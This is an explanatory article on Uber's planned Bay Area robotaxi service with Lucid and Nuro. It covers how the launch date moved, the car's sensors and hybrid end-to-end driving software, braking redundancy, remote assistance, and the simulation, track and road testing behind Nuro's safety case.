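# Uber's Lucid–Nuro robotaxi and its planned San Francisco Bay Area launch

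## The launch plan and how its date moved

Uber plans to offer driverless rides in the San Francisco Bay Area using the Gravity, an electric SUV made by Lucid and equipped with Nuro's self-driving system. On 24 November 2026, the three companies announced that they had begun testing the cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. Employees will ride next, and the companies now expect to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027, rather than in late 2026 as they had earlier planned. As of early December, the public could not book rides.

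The driverless tests cover only Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, four neighboring cities well south of San Francisco, according to Kothari's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* on the car site InsideEVs. The partners intend to add more Bay Area cities in 2027. They also test in Houston, but with a person still behind the wheel, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). Maxwell (2026) writes in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, on the local news site SFist, that the employee rides should begin "in the coming months".

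A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire with no human driver. The Gravity is not yet strictly a robotaxi, since it has no paying passengers. The companies describe Nuro's system as Level 4 on the industry's standard scale of driving automation. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set limits and needs no human to take over there. These limits, called its operating domain, are the places, speeds, hours and weather in which it may drive. The state permit for the current tests sets limits of this kind, allowing driving in two counties, by day or night, at up to 45 miles an hour.

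Level 4 describes what engineers designed a system to do, so a company can use the label long before it trusts the car to drive unsupervised. Lucid and its partners called Nuro's system Level 4 in July 2025, when the first Gravity prototype was driving itself only on a closed track (Nuro had by then run other driverless vehicles for five years). During road tests, a trained safety operator sits in the driver's seat, watches the system and takes control if it errs. The change in November was the removal of this operator.

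### Who does what

Lucid, based in Newark, California, builds the car in Casa Grande, Arizona, and installs the self-driving hardware on the assembly line. Nuro, founded in 2016 and based in Mountain View, supplies the Nuro Driver, its package of sensors, computer and software. Nuro also runs the road tests and leads work on the safety case, the structured argument that the car is safe enough for service. Uber provides the app and the riders, and it designed what passengers see and touch in the cabin.

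According to the release announcing the partnership (Lucid, 2025), Uber or its fleet partners will own and operate the cars, and riders will be able to book the cars only through Uber.

An Uber spokesperson said in October 2025 that the cars for the public service would be separate from the engineering fleet, the prototypes on which Nuro tests its system. Before the launch, then, Nuro has to finish validating its system on one set of cars, Lucid has to build another set, and Uber has to be ready to run the new cars. A problem at any one of the companies could delay the other two.

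### From "late 2026" to early 2027

The companies announced their partnership on 17 July 2025. Uber said it aimed to deploy at least 20,000 of the cars over six years, starting in an unnamed "major US city". Maxwell places this announcement at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference, but the companies' release is dated 17 July. In September, Lucid delivered the first cars of the engineering fleet to Nuro.

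On 29 October 2025, Uber named the Bay Area as the first market, with a launch planned for late 2026. Associated Press' *Uber plans to offer autonomous taxi rides in San Francisco* (2025) reports both the place and the date, so Uber had chosen the region more than three months before its February 2026 statements to investors, which people sometimes take as the origin of that choice. A Nuro spokesperson said that people were still driving the test cars by hand, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Rolls Out in San Francisco With Lucid, Nuro Robotaxis*, and Nuro did not yet have all the permits it would need. Four weeks later, Lucid (2025) promised milestones "over the next 12+ months" in a post on its site. Twelve months from that post ended on 25 November 2026, so even then the plan left little room for delay.

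Nuro's system began driving the cars on Bay Area roads in December 2025, with safety operators supervising. On 5 January 2026, at the CES technology trade show in Las Vegas, the partners showed a "production intent" Gravity, meaning a car close to the final design that the factory is supposed to build in quantity. In the release for the show, Lucid (2026) expected production to start later that year, "pending final validation", and the Bay Area service to open later that year too.

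Uber's next statement came on 4 February, in its *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026) to investors. Chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi said he was "very bullish" about the Bay Area and that the company was making progress toward "our own AV [autonomous vehicle] deployments there within the next 12 months".

In April, selected Uber employees began requesting rides in the app, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*. The car drove itself, with a safety operator as backup. Electrek (2026), a news site for electric vehicles, called these "public test rides", but the riders were Uber employees on public roads. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later gave Nuro permission to test the Gravity without a safety operator, and Electrek still expected the Bay Area launch that year. S&P Global's *Uber, Nuro, Lucid plan Houston robo-taxi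 rollout by 2027* also expected it that year, and put the start of service in Houston, the second market, in mid-2027.

The wordings vary more than the plan did:

| Date of statement | Source | Launch wording | Latest day that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | Lucid | "later next year", city not named | 31 December 2026 |
| 29 October 2025 | Lucid's social media post, in Transport Topics | "aiming to launch in late 2026" | 31 December 2026 |
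| 25 November 2025 | Lucid | "later next year" | 31 December 2026 |
| 5 January 2026 | Lucid | "later this year" | 31 December 2026 |
| 4 February 2026 | Uber | "within the next 12 months" | 4 February 2027 |
| 2026, after the April rides began | Electrek | "later this year" | 31 December 2026 |
| 24 November 2026 | The three partners, as reported by Kothari | first quarter of 2027 | 31 March 2027 |

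The twelve months in the February statement run five weeks into 2027, probably because twelve is a round number and not because Uber already expected a delay. Electrek was still reporting a 2026 launch after April. The statement is also vague. "Deployments" could mean a public service or something smaller, and Khosrowshahi did not mention Lucid or Nuro in that sentence. The October and January statements are firmer, so they are a better basis for holding Uber to a date. Still, the launch could miss even the February timeframe, which ends on 4 February 2027, if it comes in the last eight weeks of the newly announced quarter.

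It is unclear why the launch date moved. GeekRadar, Kothari and Maxwell all covered the November announcement, but none reports a reason from the companies. Of the three, only GeekRadar mentions that the partners had earlier aimed to carry customers before the end of 2026.

Lucid delivered the first test cars in September 2025, the system was driving them on public roads by December, and employees were riding with a safety operator by April. Tests without an operator began more than seven months later, the longest gap between steps so far. By 24 November only 37 days of the year remained, and the partners had yet to put employees in a driverless car. A launch in 2026 would have meant rushing or skipping that step. This explains why the old date had become unrealistic by November, but not what delayed the driverless tests. The cause could have been the software, the permit, the cars (Kothari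 reports that those now in the tests have upgraded hardware as well as software) or something else.

The delay is small so far, about three months counting from the end of December to the end of March. The new date gives the partners roughly four months from the first driverless tests to complete the employee rides and open to the public.

### Why the Bay Area

The companies' public reasons for starting in the Bay Area are mostly sentimental. In a statement, Uber's chief product officer, Sachin Kansal, called the region "the birthplace of transformative technology" and said it was "only fitting" to begin there (Fuentes, 2025, *Uber announces plans to roll out robotaxis in San Francisco*). Lucid wrote of its "California roots".

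There are also more practical reasons for choosing the Bay Area, though the companies did not cite them. All three are based there, so engineers can work close to the cars they are testing. Before the Gravity program reached the road, Nuro already held state permits for driverless testing and deployment in parts of the South Bay, the area around the southern end of San Francisco Bay. Uber also had no driverless rides to offer in San Francisco, its home city, while Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was selling them there through its own app.

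In the February remarks, Khosrowshahi explained more fully to investors why San Francisco suits robotaxis. He said that residents take readily to new technology and earn more than people elsewhere, the city is dense, trips are short, the weather is mild, and the rules are more permissive than in most places. Investors had watched Waymo succeed there and worried about Uber's prospects in other cities. Khosrowshahi warned them that San Francisco is unusual, "perhaps the perfect city to showcase the technology" for companies trying to raise money.

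If that is right, a good first few months for Uber in the Bay Area would be weak evidence of how the same cars will do in Houston. Khosrowshahi was describing San Francisco, but the driverless tests began in suburbs. Palo Alto and Sunnyvale share the city's mild weather, high incomes and taste for technology, but they are much less dense, and riders there may well need to go farther. Kothari and Maxwell do not report which cities the public service will cover on its first day, so it is hard to know how many of San Francisco's advantages Uber will have at the start.

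### Uber's first attempt

Uber has tested self-driving cars in San Francisco before, using its own technology. In December 2016, under its then chief executive Travis Kalanick, the company put them on the city's streets without the permits the DMV required. About a week later, the agency ordered Uber to take them off the road, as Maxwell recounts.

Testing continued in Tempe, Arizona, where one of Uber's self-driving Volvos flipped over after a collision in March 2017. A year later, another Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The safety operator in the driver's seat was watching a television show on a phone. The death exposed a general weakness in supervised testing. Safety operators can prevent crashes only while they are paying attention, and it is hard to stay attentive when the system drives well most of the time.

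Over the same period, Uber was fighting a Google lawsuit over trade secrets. The suit concerned Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had left Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, and later led Uber's. A court convicted Levandowski in 2020, and President Trump pardoned him in 2021. Uber gave up on building its own self-driving system and agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer.

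Since then Uber has paid to get back into self-driving through partners. By October 2025, according to Transport Topics, it had made more than a dozen deals with robotaxi developers within a year. It has since added others, including one with the electric-vehicle maker Rivian that could bring as many as 50,000 cars. Khosrowshahi argues that a working self-driving system is only one part of the business. A robotaxi company also needs a very good safety record, rules that let it operate, affordable cars in large numbers, people on the ground to look after them, and enough ride requests to keep them busy. Uber believes its greatest strength is in supplying ride requests, because it already has the riders and can run a hybrid network that sends either a human driver or a robotaxi to each request. The robotaxis can then stay busy in slow hours while human drivers cover the peaks. Khosrowshahi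 expects self-driving technology to become a commodity that many companies can supply, which would give the advantage to whoever brings in the most riders.

The weak point is the prediction that self-driving systems will become commodities. If several developers end up with systems of similar quality, each will want access to Uber's customers, but a developer that stays well ahead can sell rides in its own app and keep the whole fare. Waymo is already moving toward selling rides on its own. It now offers rides through Uber in Austin and Atlanta, but it plans to end that arrangement and launch its own app in both cities in January 2028.

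The Lucid and Nuro deal gives Uber some protection here because the partners created the robotaxi exclusively for Uber's platform. That protection is limited because Nuro's business is licensing its system, the Nuro Driver, which it also markets to other robotaxi fleets and to carmakers.

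## How the car drives itself

Nuro wants to license its system for many kinds of vehicle, so it keeps its driving software separate from the software that controls a particular car's steering and brakes. Nuro's Tilo Schwarz told the trade publication Driving Vision News that the aim is something like a human driver, who can use the same driving skills in different cars (Dickmann, 2026). In the Gravity, Nuro's system works out where the car should go and how fast, and Lucid's systems make the car do it.

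Pick-ups and drop-offs are among the most technically demanding parts of a robotaxi service, according to The Next Web, and Uber used its employee rides in April to test them. Suppose a rider is waiting outside a restaurant. A delivery van is double-parked, a cyclist is coming up from behind, and people are stepping off the sidewalk between parked cars. The Gravity has to find a legal gap near the rider, slow down, pull in without cutting off the cyclist, and stop with enough room to open a door.

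### What the sensors measure

The Gravity carries cameras, lidar and radar around its body and in a low roof module that the companies call the halo. Together the sensors cover all directions, according to the January release from Lucid and its partners. *Nuro Driver's next-gen sensor architecture revealed* (Awan, 2025) describes a lower-profile sensor layout that Nuro announced shortly before the Uber deal.

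Cameras record color and fine detail, which the car needs to tell a red light from a green one or read the hours on a no-stopping sign. They do not measure distance directly, so the software must estimate it from the images. They also work poorly in darkness, glare and heavy rain, or when the lens is dirty. Better hardware helps with difficult light. According to Waymo (2026), its newest cameras can pick out details in deep shadow even with high beams shining into them.

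Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times the echoes. The distance to an object is *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the pulse's round-trip time. An echo from a parked car 20 meters away arrives after about 133 billionths of a second. Thousands of these measurements give a three-dimensional outline of the street, by day or night. The Gravity's lidars are solid-state, meaning they have no spinning assembly. This makes them easier to build into a car, but each one faces a fixed direction, so a car needs several to cover its surroundings. Fog, spray and heavy rain scatter the laser light, and dark surfaces reflect little of it.

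Radar uses radio waves, which get through fog, rain and darkness much better. It also measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. The change is about 2*vf*/*c*, where *v* is the object's speed toward the radar, *f* is the radar's frequency and *c* is the speed of light. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radars, a cyclist closing at 5 meters per second raises the frequency by about 2,600 hertz. A pedestrian crossing straight in front of the car hardly changes it, since they move neither toward the radar nor away from it. Radar is also poor at separating objects that are close together, and the strong echo from a metal van can hide the weak one from a person standing beside it. Nuro's sensors include imaging radars, which have finer resolution than ordinary ones, according to Nuro's *Autonomous driving for all roads and rides*.

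For nearly two decades, engineers broadly agreed that a self-driving car needed several kinds of sensor to cover for one another's weaknesses. Tesla broke with that view in 2016 and chose to rely on cameras, as Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* recounts. Schwarz did not rule out a camera-only car, but told Dickmann that Nuro uses all three kinds of sensor by default unless it can prove that one of them adds nothing to safety in a given operating domain. That default seems right for a car with nobody at the wheel. The van outside the restaurant still blocks the view of all three, so the software has to allow for someone walking out from behind it.

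The operating domain also determines how far the sensors need to reach. A car braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops. At a gentle 2 meters per second squared, it needs about 31 meters to stop from 25 mph and about 101 meters from 45 mph, the limit in the current test permit. Both figures exclude the distance the car travels while its software reacts. The car therefore needs long-range sensors on fast roads and good close-range coverage at crowded curbs. Schwarz said that Nuro first decides on the domain and its safety goals, then works out which sensors it needs.

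The January release does not give the number, range or makers of the Gravity's sensors. Nuro's product page refers to a "proprietary sensor suite", but Schwarz said that Nuro used to build its own radar and lidar and now buys standard automotive sensors from major suppliers. The product page may be older, or "proprietary" may refer to how Nuro combines the parts. According to NVIDIA's *Ready to Roll*, Nuro also planned microphones to detect sirens and a system to clean the sensors. The January release mentions neither, so it is unclear whether the Gravity has them.

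### From raw data to a model of the street

The sensor data goes to a computer based on Drive AGX Thor, which the chipmaker Nvidia sells for self-driving cars. Nvidia designed its chip architecture to suit transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models. Arm, another chip company, designed the general-purpose processor cores, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Nuro Expands Autonomous Technology Leadership with a New Business Model* (2024).

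In the Uber cars, Nvidia also supplies the lowest layers of software, such as device drivers, and Nuro writes everything above them. According to Turing Post, Nvidia's operating software for these computers, DriveOS, brings in sensor data, processes images and speeds up AI calculations. Nvidia sells driving software too, but Schwarz's description implies that the Gravity uses Nuro's instead.

The software then combines the sensors' data. Nuro describes its platform as using early fusion, which means this happens before the software decides what objects are present. Another method is to detect objects separately for each sensor and merge the lists afterward.

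The difference matters when someone is half hidden behind the van. The camera might detect a shoulder, the lidar a few points at knee height, and the radar a faint echo. In an invented example, the odds that a person is there are 1 to 100 before the car has any data, and each clue multiplies those odds by ten. Any one clue raises the odds to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%, and a detector using only that clue might well discard it. If the clues are independent, all three together raise the odds to 10 to 1, or about 91%. In practice the clues overlap, but the main attraction of early fusion is that it can combine weak clues before any are discarded.

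A network trained on combined data can come to depend on a particular set of sensors. To avoid this, Nuro, which has changed its sensors several times, trains its software on data from the different sets. Schwarz told Dickmann that this way "the AI learns the scene, not the sensor artifacts".

The result is a model of the scene, which the software updates as the car moves. For each object, the model records a class, such as pedestrian or van, and a track, which shows where the object has been and how fast it is moving. Outside the restaurant, the model would include the cyclist's speed, the position of the van and the size of the gap beyond it.

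Nvidia says the Nuro Driver combines sensor processing and AI driving in a single central computer. This saves wiring and lets the software use all the data at once, but it also makes the car dependent on that computer. Nvidia mentions redundancy in "safety-critical systems" without giving details. It is unclear from the January release whether the Gravity has a second computer that could stop the car if the main one failed.

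### What the car knows from a map

Many self-driving systems also use a high-definition map, a detailed record of lanes, curbs, signs and traffic lights that the company prepares in advance. The car compares its sensor data with the map to find its exact position, and the map gives it the layout of a junction before its sensors can detect it. But when a street changes, such as when a city turns a parking lane into a bike lane, the map is wrong until someone updates it.

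Nuro used tools of this kind for its earlier driverless deployments. Its *Exploring HD Mapping that Scales* (2024) says that once-rare limitations become more frequent as the company's operating domain grows, and gives the upkeep of high-definition maps as a perfect example. Nuro now says the car starts with a cheap, simpler map, and an AI model fills in and corrects the details from live sensor data. According to Nuro, the model identifies features including road signs, crosswalks, lane restrictions and right-of-way.

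If the stored map shows a loading zone and a bike lane at the curb, but the live data shows that workers have put cones across half of the loading zone, the car needs to give priority to the cones.

Nuro writes that it is "developing" this approach, so the Gravity may not be using all of it yet. In its product descriptions, Nuro doesn't specify how detailed the stored map is, how often it is updated, or what the car does when the map and the sensors disagree. Nuro co-founder Jiajun Zhu wrote about the general question of mapping in a post, *The Map Debate* (2026). The amount of surveying each new neighborhood requires affects how quickly Uber could expand the service beyond the four cities where the driverless tests began.

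### Predicting what others will do

Besides identifying the objects around the car, the software has to predict what each road user might do over the next few seconds. There is usually more than one possibility. A cyclist could slow down behind the robotaxi or swing out to pass it, and a rider could wait on the sidewalk or walk into the road to meet the car.

The car's own behavior also affects what the cyclist does. The cyclist will probably pass on the left if the car signals early and slows down gradually, but may have nowhere to go if it brakes suddenly. Nuro uses what it calls a behavior world model. World models are AI models that predict how a scene will develop, including in response to the car's actions. Nuro says its version produces human-like driving decisions along with reasoning in ordinary language.

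The software uses these predictions to plan a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. A common method is to generate many candidates and score them for safety, legality, comfort and progress. For a pick-up, the score would also have to reflect how far the rider must walk and whether a door would open into the bike lane. The software replans many times a second, so it can abandon the gap beyond the van if another car takes it. Nuro says the system can pull over at the end of a route and parallel park, but its product descriptions do not cover how the system chooses a stopping place or what it does when every legal space is full.

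### What "end-to-end" means here

Older self-driving systems divide this work into modules. One program detects objects, another predicts their movements, and a third plans the path. Engineers decide what information passes between these programs. In an end-to-end system, a single AI model learns the whole task, from sensor data to driving output. During training, driving errors can lead to adjustments anywhere in the model, so it learns for itself what information is useful.

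An end-to-end system can save a great deal of labor. Yoshida reports in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that, according to Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, a company using this approach needs fewer people to label objects in training data and fewer programmers to write the code that connects the modules. The approach can also preserve information that a modular system would discard. If the detection module passes along only "pedestrian, 8 meters, standing still", the planner doesn't receive the information that the person is looking down at a phone.

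Schwarz gave Dickmann the example of a police officer waving traffic through. Programmers cannot write a rule for every gesture, but a model can learn to interpret gestures from examples. It can also learn to interpret a rider beckoning the car forward or a van driver motioning for it to wait.

The disadvantage is that the model's choices are hard to explain. In the purest version, the model turns camera images directly into steering commands, with no intermediate steps that an engineer can easily inspect. Waymo (2026) warns that such a system risks "black box failures". If the car pulls in too close to the cyclist, its engineers may not know whether it failed to detect the cyclist, misjudged the cyclist's speed or learned to leave too little room.

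Nuro combines the two approaches. The January release describes an "end-to-end AI foundation model" that blends AI with "clear, verifiable safety logic", and Schwarz called the design a hybrid. The model learns complicated interactions from data, but it also has to output objects, classes and tracks that engineers can check, for instance by measuring how well the system detects a particular kind of object at a given distance in the rain. Nuro probably gives up part of the saving that Koopman described, since testing those outputs requires correctly labeled examples. Zhu seems to share Schwarz's doubts about purely end-to-end systems, since *The Architecture Debate* (2026) is subtitled "E2E Systems and the Myth of AV 2.0".

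Schwarz said that Nuro also uses these outputs to "enforce safety constraints" and has separate safety monitors. Neither the interview nor the January release lists the constraints. A typical one might require the car to be able to stop within the distance it can confirm is clear. If the van hides everything more than 10 meters ahead, and the car can count on braking at 4 meters per second squared, its speed should stay below √(2 × 4 × 10), or about 9 meters per second (20 mph), and somewhat lower after allowing for reaction time. A model that had learned from human drivers might pass the van at 25 mph, because most of them do and usually nothing happens, but the rule would make it slow down.

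The rule could not drive the car alone because it does not cover which gap to choose, what the officer's wave means or whether the cyclist is about to yield. A car that relied only on rules like this would also stop often on a crowded street, since there is nearly always somewhere a person could be hiding. So the learned model makes the judgments, within limits set by the rules.

The protection the rules give depends on where their information comes from. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, and the rule checks the path against the same model's list of objects, the path will pass. A monitor that uses separate sensor processing might still catch the error. Waymo describes its monitor as an independent system that checks every trajectory its driving software proposes, although that monitor also uses AI. It is unclear from Dickmann's interview how independent Nuro's monitors are, which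 is probably the most important thing to know about them. Monitors that are too sensitive also create a risk, because false alarms cause hard braking and make the car more likely to be hit from behind.

Nuro shares its general design with Nvidia, whose driving software also pairs an end-to-end model with a conventional safety system, according to Turing Post. This suggests that developers increasingly agree that both parts are needed, but it is not evidence of how well Nuro's version works.

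### From a request to the brakes

Once the software has chosen a trajectory, the car has to follow it. Schwarz described a small interface through which Nuro's system sends the car commands for steering, braking and acceleration and receives signals about the car's condition. Nuro connected its system to two new vehicle models in a year, which Schwarz offered as evidence that the method works.

To slow the car, Nuro's software requests a rate of deceleration rather than a specific hydraulic pressure, and Lucid's system determines how to deliver it, according to Lucid's *Robotaxi Readiness* (2026). The car can use regenerative braking, in which its electric motors act as generators and return energy to the battery, or hydraulic brakes, which press pads against discs.

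If a Gravity weighs 3,000 kilograms with its passengers, Lucid's system needs a braking force of 3,000 × 2, or 6,000 newtons, to slow it at 2 meters per second squared. The motors might supply 4,500 newtons and the hydraulic brakes the other 1,500. (These figures are only for illustration.) A nearly full battery can take in little energy, so the hydraulic brakes would then have to provide most of the force. With fewer passengers, the car would need less force. In each case, Nuro's software sends the same deceleration command and, if the system works properly, the car slows in the same way.

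This arrangement suits both companies because Nuro can move its software to another car without learning how that car's brakes work, and Lucid keeps control of a system it designed. But it also means that the car can stop in the wrong place even when Nuro's plan is sound, if Lucid's system delivers less braking than planned. Duplicate pressure and position sensors are supposed to prevent this by reporting the available braking force to the software, which can then start slowing earlier or abandon the gap. Lucid says its engineers and Nuro's work together to agree on safety assumptions and control logic, and test the combined system before deployment.

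The steering also has duplicate sensors for wheel angle and torque (twisting force). Lucid does not say what form Nuro's steering commands take, or whether a second motor can turn the wheels if the main one fails.

### Losing a brake sensor

When part of the brakes fails in an ordinary car, a warning light comes on and the driver usually presses the pedal harder and pulls over. A robotaxi has no driver to do this, so its brakes have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a part fails, at least well enough to stop the car safely. Self-driving cars typically need duplicate steering, braking, power and communication systems for this reason, according to EVMagz. It also quotes Lucid's finance chief, Taoufiq Boussaid, who described the Gravity's "redundant architecture" as a reason it suited the project. The partners' original announcement, which the law firm O'Melveny reproduced,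 also cited redundant electrical and control systems.

Lucid writes that the Gravity has a fail-operational braking path and that stopping remains "stable and reliable" if a component fails. It does not describe a particular fault from start to finish. The following sequence is therefore an illustration of how such a system could work, assuming that the car is pulling in at 15 mph and one of two brake-pressure sensors suddenly reads zero:

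1. Lucid's brake controller compares the two pressure readings and finds that they disagree. This reveals a fault, but not which sensor is wrong.
2. The controller checks other evidence. The position sensors show that the brake mechanism has moved as far as it should, and the wheels are slowing at the requested rate. Both facts fit the sensor that still shows pressure, so the controller ignores the one reading zero.
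3. The car keeps slowing at 2 meters per second squared. From 15 mph, it stops in about 11 meters, the same as it would have without the fault.
4. Through the interface, Lucid's system reports the fault to Nuro's software. The brakes still work, but they have lost a backup, and another failure could be more serious.
5. Nuro's software cancels the pick-up. It finishes pulling in if the space is still clear, or goes slowly to the nearest safe place, and keeps the car parked until someone inspects it. The rider gets another car.

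A Level 4 system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. This means the car has stopped and the danger to people in and around it is as low as circumstances allow. Stopping immediately is not always safest, since the car could end up on railroad tracks or in the middle of a junction. If a sensor fails, driving a short distance to the curb is probably safer, though a car with a leaking brake line may need to stop where it is.

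Duplicate parts protect the car only if the same event is unlikely to disable both. Suppose each of two braking paths has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. But if 1% of failures come from a shared cause, such as a fault in a common power supply or a bug in the same software, the chance rises to about 1 in a million. The protection therefore depends on how well Lucid has separated the two paths' power, wiring and software. In its account, Lucid doesn't explain this or say whether the car keeps all or only part of its braking force after a failure.

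Nuro tests how the car responds to faults by causing them on purpose. Schwarz told Dickmann that the company simulates some faults, such as sensor dropouts and timing errors, and creates others in a real car on a closed track.

### Help from a distance

Even when all its parts work, the car may encounter a situation it cannot resolve itself, such as a street fair closing the road or a truck blocking the only lane. It can then stop and wait for remote assistance, which is advice from staff elsewhere. A staff member might look at the camera images and confirm that the car may cross the center line to get around the truck. The car's software would still do the driving and watch for oncoming traffic.

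In its answers to common safety questions, Nuro writes that its teleoperations system lets human operators "take control of vehicles if necessary". This sounds like remote driving, in which a person steers or brakes over a data connection. The statement is not specifically about the Gravity, and some of the same answers concern delivery vehicles, so it may describe a system developed for Nuro's small delivery robots. Nuro does not state there how fast a remotely controlled car may go, when staff may take over, or how many cars one person watches.

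Remote staff cannot take the place of the safety operator in an emergency. With even a modest delay of a quarter of a second for sending video out and a command back, a car at 25 mph would travel nearly 3 meters, and the person also needs time to react. If someone steps out from behind a van, the car has to brake without help. Staff also see only what the car's sensors send them, and they can do nothing if the connection drops. Remote assistance is useful once the car has stopped safely and cannot continue on its own. The number of such stops will affect both traffic and the cost of running the service.

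### What the rider sees and controls

As the Gravity arrives, lights on the roof halo show the rider's initials, which should help riders identify their car when several people are waiting for similar ones. The lights also show the ride's status from pick-up to drop-off. The car can carry up to six passengers, according to the January release from Lucid and its partners.

Passengers use screens inside the car to control the heated seats, temperature and music. The screens also show what the car has detected around it and its planned path, including when it is yielding, changing lanes or slowing for a light. In an image that Lucid released, the screen shows a right turn across a crosswalk with the message "Waiting for pedestrians". As GeekRadar points out, a passenger in the back may not be able to see the person in front of the car, and there is no driver to ask why it has stopped.

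Nuro's hybrid design should make displays like this easier to produce, because the system already outputs objects and tracks for the screen to draw. The message may be less reliable than the picture. The companies do not explain how the software chooses the message, and an AI model can produce a plausible reason for a decision that differs from the real one. This hardly matters during a short wait at a crosswalk, but after a sudden stop or a collision, investigators could not rely on the message and would need the recorded sensor data and the car's commands.

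Riders can also contact support or ask the car to pull over. The release describes this as a request, so the software presumably looks for a suitable place before stopping, as it would for a drop-off. That is sensible in fast traffic but could frustrate a rider who feels ill or threatened and wants to get out immediately. The release does not mention a separate emergency stop or specify whether Uber's or Nuro's staff answer support calls. Support agents also need a quick way to reach whoever can send the car guidance, especially if a passenger has noticed a danger that the software has missed.

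## Road tests and the evidence of safety

Before Uber can sell rides, Nuro has to show that the Gravity is safe enough with nobody ready to take the wheel. No single test can show this. Nuro can repeat a dangerous situation on a track as often as it likes, but a track lacks most of what happens on a real street, and dangerous situations are rare on public roads. Nuro therefore tests in stages and combines the results in a safety case.

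### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this car can safely carry passengers on the streets of Palo Alto, day or night, at up to 45 mph". Engineers split the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. One might be that the car detects a pedestrian in dark clothes from 50 meters away at night, and the evidence for it might be a few hundred night tests. Others concern broken parts, maintenance and remote staff. Engineers also have to explain why the evidence is enough, and this explanation is often the weak point. For example, night tests on a dry track do not support a claim about wet roads.

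Some companies also estimate the total risk. Zoox (2026), Amazon's robotaxi company, adds up the risk that remains within its chosen operating domain and aims to be "significantly safer than a human driver". A common method is to multiply three numbers for each hazard and add up the results: how often the situation arises, how often the car crashes in it, and how often such a crash kills someone. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once every 10,000 miles, the car hits the pedestrian in 1 in 10,000 of those cases, and 5% of the collisions are fatal. That hazard adds one death per 2 billion miles. The total leaves out any hazard that nobody thought of, so it can be far too low.

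RTTNews' *Lucid, Nuro, Uber to Launch Premium Robotaxi Program for Global Uber Platform* reported in July 2025 that Nuro would build the Gravity's safety case across "dozens of categories". Nuro puts the number at 40 for a driverless release. Its commercial, safety, legal and policy teams first set goals, which engineers turn into requirements. The engineers test parts of the software against these requirements, then the whole system, and finally the car on public roads.

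According to Nuro's *Scaling Safety* (2025), the company models its risk management on an order of the Federal Aviation Administration. That agency must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, but no federal agency does the same for self-driving software. Nuro sets its own pass marks, and it has not published those marks, the list of 40 categories, the results or the Gravity's safety case.

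Uber's *2025 Safety Guidelines for Autonomous Mobility and Delivery Providers* (2025) include a framework for assessing partners, but Uber has not published an assessment of Nuro. Other developers disclose more about their reasoning. For instance, Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) follows the structure of the company's safety case, though the report is Aurora's own account.

### Simulation

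When a safety operator brakes because a cyclist has swerved toward the car, engineers can check whether the car would have stopped by itself by running the software on the recorded data with the operator's braking removed. But in a simple replay, other road users don't react to the simulated car. If it stops earlier than the real one did, the recorded driver behind passes straight through it. Nuro therefore uses "smart agents", simulated road users that respond to what the car does. It also adds invented elements to real recordings and measures delays in the software, since a car going 45 mph travels another 2 meters with each extra tenth of a second.

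Simulation is best for testing the same event many times. If engineers choose ten values each for a pedestrian's speed, starting point, timing and visibility, they can run all 10,000 combinations overnight, and run them again after every software change.

But all 10,000 runs share the same assumptions. If the simulated pedestrians are more predictable than real ones, the results will overstate the car's safety, and more runs will not correct this. The most useful figure would be how well Nuro's simulations predict what its cars do on the road. Nuro has not published that, or how many simulated miles it has run for the Gravity.

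### The closed course in Las Vegas

Nuro opened its own test track in Las Vegas in 2021. Staff can rearrange the junctions and traffic lights to copy situations the fleet has met (Nuro, 2025). They use moving platforms, obstacles and people to stage events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for in traffic, such as a pedestrian emerging from a hidden spot at night, an erratic cyclist or an unlit traffic light. Nuro tests new software on the track before using it on public roads. These tests check whether real sensors detect the pedestrian and real brakes stop a heavy SUV in time, which a simulation can only estimate.

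*Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver From Their Bay Area* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nuro also ran the car on the track with no driver before the November tests. In those runs, the car encountered pedestrians and road users who ignored the right of way. Nuro has not published how many runs it did or how many the car failed.

The strength of the evidence from a track test depends on how many times the test is repeated. If a car fails a test with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A car that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 times in a row, so after 300 clean runs engineers can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. That many runs takes a lot of track time for one scenario, and hitting 1 in every 100 pedestrians who step out would still be a terrible record. Track tests are better at exposing a serious fault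 than at proving that a rare one is absent, and they cover only the situations that somebody thought to build.

### Supervised driving in the Bay Area and Houston

Public roads supply situations that nobody would think to include in a test plan. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, has described one of its cars meeting a woman in a wheelchair who was chasing a duck around the road with a broom.

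The companies said in their CES announcement that supervised autonomous driving of the Gravity had begun in December 2025 (Chowdhry, 2026, *Lucid, Nuro, And Uber Unveil Global Robotaxi, Begin Autonomous Road Testing*). Kothari gives January instead, probably because the companies announced it that month. Kothari also writes that more than 100 cars have been testing since then, but the fleet cannot have been that large for the whole period. In October 2025 Uber expected it to pass a hundred "in the coming months" (Bloomberg, 2025, *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis*), and in April Nuro still described it as nearing 100 (Electrek, *Uber begins early test rides of Lucid Gravity robotaxis equipped with Nuro*). The fleet had passed 100 by November.

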